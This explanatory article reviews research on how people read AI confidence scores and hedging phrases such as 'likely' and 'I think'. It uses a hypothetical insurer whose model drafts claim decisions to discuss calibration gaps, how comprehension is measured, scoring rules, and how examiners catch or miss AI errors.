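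Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found a percentage vague without an explanation of where it came from. Percentages also help the insurer because a manager can compare them with the share of decisions that turn out to be correct, which isn't possible with a label like "high" until someone specifies which scores it covers.

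## How people read words of likelihood and answers without any score

The letter about the burst pipe may contain no percentage or "high confidence" label. If a language model wrote it, it might read "this loss is probably not covered" or "this loss is not covered". The policyholder must then judge from the wording alone whether the decision is right.

Language models express confidence in phrases because they learn from human writing, where people mostly show doubt with hedges such as "probably" or "I think" rather than percentages. These hedges may not match the model's token probabilities, which chatbots don't normally display. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the models were prompted to express their confidence, on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

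### What people mean by "likely"

Researchers have been asking people to turn words of likelihood into numbers for over half a century. In 1985, the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten were studying how consistently people interpret them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) review this work in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* and report that people attach very different numbers to the same word. The number also depends on the context and on the reader's expertise and prior beliefs.

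In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions of likelihood. For most words, the average probability people assigned was similar from one group to another. The exception was "possible", which some people took to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so probably few of them meant the average of about 37%.

Even a stable average is a poor guide to how one reader will interpret a word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled older ratings of 115 expressions in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, where "likely" averaged about 66%. Yet about half of the Scottish avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

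People's estimates also depend on whether the word is positive or negative. The probabilities they give "likely" and "unlikely" ought to add up to 100%, but in Mosteller and Youtz's averages they add up to only 85%. Suppose one policyholder gets a letter saying the loss is "unlikely" to be covered, and another gets a letter saying it is "likely" not to be covered. Going by those averages, the first will put the chance of cover 15 percentage points lower, although the letters were meant to be equivalent. Later studies found that people are also less precise when they put numbers on negative phrases.

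When a statement contains several phrases about likelihood, listeners tend to average them, according to Budescu and Wallsten (1995), cited by Duan and colleagues. They would therefore take "We are confident that the exclusion possibly applies" to mean something between "confident" and "possibly", whatever its author intended.

### Readers in seven languages

Most of this research concerns phrases that people wrote or that researchers put on a list, but Terranova and colleagues studied phrases from an AI model. They had GPT-5 mini write answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence, in seven languages. Ten native speakers of each language then rated 80 answers each. For each answer, they set two sliders to the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the AI seemed to give it. This produced about 5,000 judgements.

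| Language | Raters kept | Average low end | Average high end | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 47% | 69% | 22 points |
| English | 10 | 39% | 61% | 23 points |
| German | 10 | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| Chinese | 8 | 41% | 66% | 24 points |
| French | 10 | 37% | 63% | 25 points |
| Japanese | 9 | 34% | 60% | 26 points |
| Hindi | 7 | 39% | 68% | 29 points |

The raters judged how sure the AI seemed and were told to ignore whether the answer was right. This differs from the perceived probability that the answer is right, since a reader can think an AI sounds 90% sure and still give it an even chance of being correct.

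Even a single reader typically took a phrase to cover a range of more than 20 percentage points. A range that wide could run from 75% to 98%, which includes the insurer's threshold.

Readers also disagreed with each other. For 11% of the expressions, their ranges fell into groups that did not overlap. In English this was usually because one person's range differed from everyone else's, but "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct" split readers more evenly. Japanese had the most splits, in a quarter of its expressions. Some of these were double hedges, such as one meaning "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some readers seem to have taken this as almost no confidence and others as low to moderate confidence.

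Readers of different languages differed most on the least and most confident answers. Italian and Hindi readers gave the least confident answers higher values than readers of the other five languages did. Japanese readers gave the most confident answers lower values than everyone else did. The wording may partly explain this, because GPT-5 mini wrote each language's answers separately, and its least confident Italian answers may have been worded more firmly. Ten readers are also too few to represent a language.

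Raters probably disagree more than these figures suggest. Terranova and colleagues dropped six of the 70 raters for giving a very confident phrase a low end below 40%, or a very doubtful phrase a high end above 60%. This check removes careless raters, but also anyone who sincerely reads a phrase in an unusual way. All six were rating phrases in Hindi, Chinese or Japanese.

### What models mean by the same phrases

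Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 phrases and compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other phrases higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged 51 among the models and 37 among people.

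If a model writes "unlikely" for a chance it would put at 20%, a reader will therefore tend to think the chance is lower than 20%. A policyholder who reads that an error in the decision is "unlikely" may feel safer than the model's estimate warrants. But the human averages come from studies published by 1990, and people may use some of these words differently now.

This argument also assumes that models choose words in line with the numbers they give when asked. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's differed by 15 points and GPT-5.4 nano's by 27, slightly worse than the 25-point average from answering 50 every time. Those two are among the small models that Burleigh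 tested as graders, and a firm with many routine cases might well choose a small model to save money.

Duan and colleagues looked instead at how well GPT-4o's phrases predicted whether its answers were right. Their method, VOCAL, assigns each phrase a number between 0 and 1 and averages the numbers for the phrases in each answer. It adjusts the numbers so that these averages predict as well as possible which answers are correct, while keeping the numbers for similarly worded phrases close together.

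| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The fitted values that Duan and colleagues list for comparison look more like rescaled rankings than success rates, because they are all multiples of 1/31. Read as success rates, the values in the last column would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe on a set of science questions. The values for rare phrases may also rest on few answers. The order is still informative. People take "very likely" as much stronger than "I think", but on these questions "I think" was the better sign that GPT-4o was right.

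### What readers take from an explanation

A model's answer usually comes with an explanation, which gives readers more to judge than a single phrase. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell from the explanation whether an answer is correct. In two experiments, 301 native English speakers in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence score. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, which the researchers call human confidence.

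GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, which most people find very hard without training. The researchers measured the models' confidence in these answers by the token probability of the chosen letter. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

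The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration errors of human and model confidence, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROCs. In the table, "default" refers to the 122 people who read each model's ordinary explanations. "Matched" refers to explanations from the second experiment, with 179 people, that were worded to fit the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
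|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers, default | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers, matched | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, readers, default | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, readers, matched | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers who saw the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. This difference between readers and models, called the discrimination gap, was between 0.14 and 0.19. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others.

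The calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers thought the answers were more accurate than they were. For GPT-4o mini it was only 0.02.

Some of this overestimation comes from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many more hard questions than a normal sample would contain. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the original trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions that participants saw. Someone who knew its usual accuracy and estimated 85% every time would have been 22 points too high. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because telling correct answers from incorrect ones doesn't require knowing how many are correct overall.

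#### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. An answer could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". It could then give a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none.

Readers were much more confident when the opening phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell which answers were correct, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. Both figures are low because each question appeared with all three phrases, whatever the model's actual confidence.

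To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers reanalyzed these ratings, keeping only those where the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as fitting a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" as 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" as anything higher. Keeping only the matching ratings narrowed the discrimination gap by one-third to two-thirds. In the remaining ratings for GPT-4o mini, readers were better calibrated than the model, which was somewhat underconfident.

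These results are probably a little better than they should be, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, which is still better than with default explanations. Another experiment, with 81 people and less formulaic wording, gave similar results to the main one. But no one in these experiments used a system whose phrases always matched its confidence, so the study can't show whether readers would rely on the phrases more over time or stop noticing them.

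Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't improve their accuracy because they could see which answers were doubtful without knowing the correct ones. Similarly, a well-placed "we are not sure" might lead a policyholder who can't interpret an insurance contract to dispute a refusal, but it wouldn't tell them the right decision.

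#### Why the wording and the probability differ

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model with fairly good internal probabilities writes explanations that don't reflect them. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

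*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) fits the second explanation. Models gave higher and worse-calibrated confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. If a tendency to please the user were the main cause, confidence should have been higher for answers in the user's message.

The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human readers and current models. Newer studies examine only the models' calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are still overconfident on average. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models stated their confidence more accurately than the human tester did, but newer models were not always better calibrated than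 older ones. The discrimination gap may therefore be larger or smaller today. The effect of length seems more likely to have lasted, since it comes from how people read.

### Answers with no sign of doubt

When an answer contains no hedge, people judge its confidence from other clues, including who or what gave it. Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo and Stephen Fleming of University College London studied this in seven experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026). Participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and after each choice they rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent seemed. The label identified the agent as another person or as a robot or computer algorithm, but the same process generated the behaviour of both.

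| Task and label | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images, "robot" with human-like behaviour | 46 | 54 |
| Images, "robot" with machine-like behaviour | 52 | 64 |
| Images, "computer algorithm" | 48 | 57 |
| Which country has more (or fewer) people | 59 | 63 |

People also changed their answers more often when contrary advice came from an algorithm than from a person. But when the task was to name the emotion on a face, the AI did not seem more confident overall than the person.

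Colombatto and Fleming suspected that the difference comes from what people believe machines are good at, and tested this with two algorithms. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the one with the better record as about four points more confident. If an insurer tells its staff that a new system is very accurate, they will probably read more confidence into its unhedged decisions.

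People also judged quick choices to be more confident than slow ones. Speed is a reasonable clue to a person's confidence, because people tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but a chatbot's delay may depend on how busy the servers are.

Participants in these experiments watched an agent make choices rather than reading its answers, and they rated how confident it seemed, not how likely it was to be right. The results suggest that "not covered", given with no score, will sound somewhat more confident from software than from a human examiner. The difference may depend on whether the policyholder sees a claims decision as a matter of fact, like a country's population, or of judgement, like reading a face.

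### A rule that looks for doubt

Suppose the insurer has no confidence scores and sends a decision to an examiner only when the model's text expresses doubt. This rule depends on the model hedging more when it is more likely to be wrong, and the evidence for that is weak. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested often expressed no doubt about wrong answers, so the rule would not have sent those answers to an examiner.

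Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, don't clearly solve this problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisive the wording of each step was, from 0 to 1. The open model QwQ-32B averaged 0.54 on a set of reasoning puzzles, where it was right 65% of the time, and 0.55 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it was right only 11% of the time. These scores describe the working and not the final answer, but a rule that searched the working for doubt would probably have treated the two sets about the same.

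Duan and colleagues measured how well hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. When they replaced each of GPT-4o's phrases with the number people attach to it, the AUROC on school mathematics problems was 0.41, which is worse than chance. A review rule based on those numbers would have tended to send correct answers to review and let wrong ones through. Fitting the numbers to GPT-4o's own record raised the AUROC to about 0.6. On other question sets and with other models, fitted numbers mostly gave an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.72, compared with 0.81 for the scores in the insurer's table.

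Searching for particular words creates further errors. "The pipe had possibly been leaking for weeks" expresses doubt about what happened, but the decision may be the same either way. "It is unlikely that the policy covers this loss" contains a word of doubt but is a fairly firm refusal. The insurer would also have to decide whether "I guess" counts as unsure, and do the same for each language it uses with customers.

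The insurer could ask the model in a separate query whether the decision is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* recommends putting the answer in the user's message so that the model doesn't treat it as its own.

A phrase-based rule is more dependable if the software bases the phrase on a score, as in the matched explanations. Suppose the insurer's system writes "not sure" for scores below 70%, "somewhat sure" for scores from 70% to 90%, and "sure" above that. In the sample of 1,000 decisions, reviewing only the "not sure" cases would send 100 decisions to an examiner, including 55 of the 152 wrong ones. Another 60 wrong decisions would go out marked "somewhat sure". Reviewing those cases too would select the same 300 decisions as the 90% threshold.

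## How comprehension is measured

Before the insurer relies on "93%" or "somewhat sure", it needs to know what its examiners and customers think those expressions mean. Most comprehension measures test either whether people know which event a score refers to or how high a probability they think it expresses, but not both.

### Asking what the score means

The simplest method is to show people a score and ask them to explain it in their own words. Researchers sort the answers into categories and count how many people gave each reading. This can reveal misreadings that a questionnaire writer would not have thought of, such as the belief that a 30% chance of rain means 3 out of 10 meteorologists expect rain.

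The weak point of using interviews to measure comprehension is sorting the answers into categories. In the nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues, four researchers independently coded some of the same interviews with hospital staff. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They wanted at least 0.67 but got between 0.44 and 0.62. After they revised their coding rules, they got between 0.42 and 0.55, so they simplified the codes and reconciled their views in a joint session. Their codes also covered trust and usability, but deciding whether someone has "understood" a score takes the same kind of judgement.

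Letting people choose among ready-made interpretations avoids having to sort their answers, but some will pick the right one by luck. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers whom Gigerenzer and colleagues questioned chose the right one of three meanings. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed at random, only half of those questioned would have known it. People with a firm wrong idea don't guess at random, so the true share was probably between a half and two-thirds. The options can also suggest meanings to people who had none in mind, so it makes sense to ask for their own words first.

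In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they use the system. This shows how misreadings happen. In the nursing study, for example, one person chose a day "because the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there", which revealed that they were looking at the height of the band instead of its width.

Interviews can also reveal when a person's interpretation shifts. Some of the chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed switched between meanings, which a single multiple-choice question would have missed. But each interview took an hour, which keeps samples small, and explaining their answers may make people more careful than they would be when busy.

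Numeracy tests measure a more general skill by counting correct answers to short problems, such as turning "1 in 1,000" into a percentage or working out how many of 1,000 ticket holders will win if each has a 1% chance. People who do badly will probably struggle with any percentage, but even those who do well may not know what a particular percentage refers to, as the rain forecasts showed. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment in which familiarity with statistics affected how well people made decisions with an AI. A numeracy test might therefore help the insurer explain why some examiners misread scores, but it can't show whether a given examiner misreads them.

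### Asking for a number

To find out how large a chance people read into a phrase, researchers ask them for a number or a range. Terranova and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest value and then fitted a single curve, called a Beta distribution, to all the ranges for one phrase. If reader *i* sets the sliders at *l* and *u*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of the curve that lies below *x*, the best curve is the one that maximises

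$$\sum_i \log\left[F(u_i) - F(l_i)\right]$$

The Beta curve for each phrase is fitted to place as much of its area as possible inside the readers' ranges, which gives an average and a spread for the phrase. But a Beta curve can't have two humps in the middle of the scale. If half the readers take "I guess" to mean 20–30% and the other half 60–70%, the curve's average will be around 45%, which is outside both ranges.

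For a numerical score, the insurer could ask its examiners, "Of 100 decisions marked 80%, how many do you expect to be correct?" The answer gives the examiner's perceived probability. The question states the reference class, so it can't test whether the examiner already knew it.

The insurer can compare these answers with its records. Suppose its examiners gave the average estimates below for the 1,000 past decisions.

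| Stated confidence | Decisions | AI's actual accuracy | Examiners' average estimate | Gap between estimate and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 200 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 93% | 400 | 93% | 90% | 3 points |
| 99% | 300 | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

A reader's calibration error is calculated like the ECE, with the reader's estimate in place of the stated confidence:

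$$E = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\left|\,\text{estimate}_s - \text{accuracy}_s\,\right|$$

The weighted average error here is 0.1 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.3 percentage points. But with a threshold of 90%, examiners see only the 300 decisions in the top two rows, where the average error is 15 points.

This error combines the examiners' mistakes with the AI's. Examiners read the 80% score as stated, so their 10-point error comes entirely from the AI's overconfidence. In the 60% row, the AI's overconfidence accounts for 15 of the 25 points, and the other 10 arise because examiners read the score as 10 points higher than stated. To measure comprehension alone, the insurer should compare the examiners' estimates with the stated scores. Comparing the estimates with actual accuracy shows how wrong examiners are likely to be about the claims they review.

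### Betting on whether the AI is right

People can bet on whether each of the AI's answers is correct, and earn a small bonus when they win, instead of giving a percentage. Li and Steyvers used such bets and calculated the calibration error as above, but replaced the average estimate with the share of bets at each score that the answer was correct.

The share of "correct" bets may differ from the probability people perceive. If both bets pay the same, the best strategy is to bet "correct" whenever the chance is above 50%. If everyone perceived an 80% chance and followed this strategy, the share would be 100%. Li and Steyvers's model assumes instead that people match their bets to the probability they perceive, betting "correct" about 80% of the time when they perceive an 80% chance. People often do this in simple repeated games, but a claims examiner who thinks about the payoff may not.

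Bets still help show whether people use a score at all. Someone who bets "correct" equally often at 60% and at 99% is probably ignoring the score, or thinks both chances are well above 50%.

### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Researchers often count how many of the AI's correct answers people accept and how many of its wrong ones they reject. These counts are easy to record, but they depend both on how likely people think the AI is to be right and on which errors they want to avoid. For example, if an AI recommends with 70% confidence that a family's claim for a flooded kitchen be refused, an examiner may understand the score and still not let the decision through, because a 30% chance of wrongly refusing the family seems too high.

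*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone deciding whether to salt a car park overnight. Salting when it doesn't freeze loses 10 points, and failing to salt when it does loses 100. If the chance of freezing is *p*, the average loss is 100*p* without salt and 10(1 − *p*) with it. These are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%, which Wu and colleagues round to 10%. On a night with a 16% chance of freezing, a sensible person therefore salts the car park while believing that it probably won't freeze, and someone who misread the 16% as 60% would also salt it.

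People can also agree with the AI without understanding it. The insurer's AI was right in 848 of its 1,000 decisions, so an examiner who approved every one without reading it would be right about 85% of the time.

Good joint performance by people and an AI does not prove that the people understood its confidence scores, either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier study in which people tended to do better when the AI's confidence was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

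Counting accepted errors as over-reliance also judges people by hindsight. An examiner who accepts a decision with a 93% chance of being right may have chosen well even if the decision turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It splits their shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

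Suppose an examiner and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no claims. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 30% chance on the rest, and its scores distinguish the two groups. An ideal examiner would follow the AI only on the first 50 and get 45 + 35 = 80 right. An examiner who always follows the AI gets 60 right, and the missing 20 are all reliance loss. An examiner who follows it on half the claims, chosen without regard to the score, gets about 50 right. That examiner follows the AI as often as the ideal one, so the missing 30 are all discrimination loss. A large discrimination loss suggests that an examiner can't interpret the scores, although they may understand the scores and choose to ignore them.

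### Separating belief from preference

Researchers can separate how people interpret an AI's answer from how they act on it by asking about each. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Participants rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the intended piece and how confident it seemed, then said what they would do next. When they saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and told right placements from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50). This suggests that they accepted the errors because they didn't recognise them, rather than because they didn't mind them. However, participants only said what they would do, and their choices had no effect on the puzzle.

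People's actions are easier to interpret when an experiment states how bad each kind of error is. Otherwise, participants have to decide for themselves, and two people with the same belief may act differently. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including the payoffs and enough about the chances to form a sound belief. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

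When a task is well defined, Hullman and colleagues can distinguish four ways a decision may go wrong. An examiner might start with a mistaken idea of how often the AI is right, misread the score, give it too little weight against other evidence, or reach a sound belief but still choose the wrong action. Only misreading the score is strictly a failure to comprehend it.

A yes-or-no choice shows only whether someone's belief is above or below the cost threshold. Researchers can learn more by asking for the probability itself and paying people according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them the highest expected payment when they report what they believe.

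Suppose the insurer pays an examiner one dollar minus the squared error. If the examiner reports probability *r* that the AI is right, the payment is 1 − (1 − *r*)² when it is right and 1 − *r*² when it is wrong. If the examiner's actual belief is *p*, the expected payment is

$$p\left[1-(1-r)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-r^2\right]$$

The slope of this expression is 2(*p* − *r*), so the payment is highest when *r* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect 79 cents for reporting 70%, 75 cents for reporting 50%, and 70 cents for reporting 100%. If the insurer subtracted the error without squaring it, the same person could expect 58 cents for honestly reporting 70% and 70 cents for exaggerating to 100%.

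The insurer can then compare the probability an examiner reports with what the examiner does. For example, an examiner might approve a decision marked 70% without a full check, when the stated costs justify one for any decision less than 90% likely to be right. If the examiner reported 70%, they understood the score but chose badly, whereas an examiner who reported 95% misread the score but acted sensibly given that reading.

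#### Problems with payment

Cautious people may move their reports towards 50% to avoid a very low payment. A binarized scoring rule deals with this by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the rule still assumes the prize is worth the same to someone whether or not the AI is right. An examiner who fears losing their job if the AI proves accurate might value the prize more in that case.

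People also report less honestly when they know how this rule works. In *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), error rates were above 40% when participants had clear information about the payments, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), reports that the errors tended towards the centre of the scale. In research on confidence scores, someone who shades their reports towards 50% will therefore look like someone who barely notices the difference between high and low scores.

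Reports were most truthful when researchers withheld the numerical details of the payments. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) followed this approach, telling participants only that honest reports gave them the best chance of a $6 bonus and letting them read about the payment formula afterwards. Participants reported a probability about the age of a person in a picture, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. One randomly chosen report determined the payment.

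*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) analyses how paying people to report their confidence in their own decisions accurately can distort those decisions. Under the squared-error formula, an examiner who gives an answer they know is wrong and reports 0% confidence in it earns the full dollar, while a sincere answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 76 cents on average. The insurer can avoid this by asking examiners how confident they are in the AI's decision, which they can't change.

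The payment must also make it worthwhile to look at the score. Wu and colleagues checked this for their car park example, with a payment of $1 per decision plus one cent per point. A participant who ignored the forecast and never salted would earn 92.0 cents on average, and one who used it perfectly would earn 94.3 cents. Because the difference is only 2.3 cents, a poor result might only show that participants didn't bother to look at the forecast.

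### What can distort the results

Most of these experiments recruit people online, and their results may not carry over to professionals such as claims examiners, who know how often claims fail and will have to answer for their mistakes. Professionals don't necessarily read scores better, though. Rollwagen and colleagues note that people in earlier studies had understood uncertainty ranges without any explanation, while the hospital staff in their own study misread them even with one.

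Feedback after every trial changes what an experiment measures. Hullman and colleagues point out that participants who learn each outcome should update their beliefs, so their later answers reflect what they have learned. Li and Steyvers's participants improved a great deal over 50 trials, so an average over the session wouldn't describe how they read the scores at the beginning or the end. A test without feedback is more realistic for examiners who rarely find out whether the AI was right.

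Researchers often include extra AI errors so that they have enough to study. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this can change how far people follow the AI. In their model, people follow the AI less if they see more errors or high-risk warnings, and follow it more if they see its advice on a larger share of cases. They discuss a Wisconsin trial in which a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wanted to treat all defendants alike might ignore the scores, and the trial would then underestimate the effect of showing them in every case. Raji and Liu support their argument with mathematical models and simulations, so the effect is plausible but hasn't been measured.

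What people say about their own understanding is poor evidence of how well they understand. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The survey didn't test whether they could, and in the nursing study confidence did not predict performance.

Averages can also hide people who read the scale backwards. Suppose eight of ten examiners take every score at face value, while the other two think a high number means a high risk of error. For a score of 60%, eight will answer 60% and two will answer 40%, an average of 56%. For a score of 90%, the average is 74%. Judging by these averages, the department seems to distrust high scores slightly, but eight examiners read them correctly and two read them backwards. Checking each person's answers would reveal this, because those two examiners'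 estimates fall as the score rises. Researchers who drop such people as inattentive would miss the problem.

### A test for the insurer's own examiners

The insurer could test its examiners with past decisions for which it knows the right answer. A session might go like this:

1. Examiners see a typical claims screen and explain in their own words what the confidence score means. They then choose among several meanings, including the chance that the decision is correct, the share of the file that the software could read, and the chance that the policy covers the loss.
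2. They see a series of scores, each with the AI's decision but without the claim file, and estimate how many of 100 such decisions are correct. Leaving out the file keeps their opinion of the claim from affecting their reading of the score.
3. They see some complete files with scores. The insurer tells them what a wrong refusal, a wrong payment and a full check each cost. For each file, they estimate the chance that the AI is right and then choose what to do.
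4. They find out how they did only at the end.

The test can include extra low-scoring cases, since examiners normally see those. But the share of correct decisions at each score should stay the same as in the records, so that examiners don't learn from the test to distrust a score more than they should. The insurer should analyse refusals and approvals separately, and look at each examiner's answers before averaging them.

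The number of answers determines how precise the results are. Suppose examiners also judge each decision simply "correct" or "wrong", and at one score level 80 of 100 judgements are "correct". If the judgements are independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

or about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements. Estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 are more efficient. If they typically differ from their average by 20 points, 100 independent estimates give a margin of about 4 points.

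One examiner's judgements tend to resemble each other. If ten examiners each make ten judgements, and any two by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be if all the judgements were independent. The margin of error grows from 8 points to about 13, and the 100 judgements are as informative as about 36 independent ones. The insurer learns more by testing more examiners than by asking the same examiners more questions.

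The AI's accuracy is also uncertain. At a score of 80%, the insurer's records show 140 correct decisions out of 200, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If 80% of 100 independent judgements at that score were "correct", the gap between the two rates would be 10 points, with a combined margin of just over 10. A small claims department could therefore detect an examiner who reads the scale backwards, or a score that nearly everyone misreads by 25 points, but it would have trouble telling a 10-point gap from chance.

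## What reviewers do with the score when a case reaches them

An examiner who receives an escalated claim sees the AI's decision and its confidence, such as "not covered" and 60%. The examiner reads the file, then approves or changes the decision. Misreading the score does harm at this stage only if it affects that choice.

In the insurer's sample of 1,000 decisions, 300 scored below 90% and went to an examiner, and 115 of those were wrong. An examiner might deal with them like this:

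| | AI decision wrong | AI decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner changes it | 69 | 37 |
| Examiner approves it | 46 | 148 |
| Total | 115 | 185 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that the examiner corrects, here 69 out of 115, or 60%. The false-overturn rate is the share of correct AI decisions that the examiner wrongly changes, 37 out of 185, or 20%. The 46 missed errors count as over-reliance on the AI, and the 37 wrong changes count as under-reliance. After review, 83 decisions are wrong, down from 115. If an examiner with the same catch rate wrongly changed 70 correct decisions, 116 would be wrong, one more than with no review.

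### How a misread score changes both rates

A careful examiner weighs the perceived probability that the AI is right against the evidence in the file. Suppose an examiner takes the score to mean a 60% chance, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The examiner then finds evidence in the file that is three times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The odds fall to 0.5 to 1, so the examiner should change the decision. A colleague who took the same score to mean 80% would start from odds of 4 to 1, end at about 1.3 to 1 after seeing the same evidence, and approve the decision.

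A standard model from signal detection theory extends this to many claims. It assumes that the examiner's impressions of correct and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. If *v* is the perceived probability and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then

$$\text{catch rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{1}{d}\log\frac{v}{1-v}\right)$$

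$$\text{false-overturn rate} = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2} - \frac{1}{d}\log\frac{v}{1-v}\right)$$

The table applies this to the insurer's 100 decisions marked 60%, of which 45 are correct. In the table, *d* is 1.5, which means an examiner given one wrong decision and one correct one could tell which was which 86% of the time.

| Perceived probability | Catch rate | False-overturn rate | Wrong decisions after review |
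|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91% | 43% | 24 |
| 45% (the true rate) | 81% | 27% | 22 |
| 60% (the stated score) | 68% | 15% | 24 |
| 70% | 57% | 9% | 28 |
| 90% | 24% | 1% | 43 |

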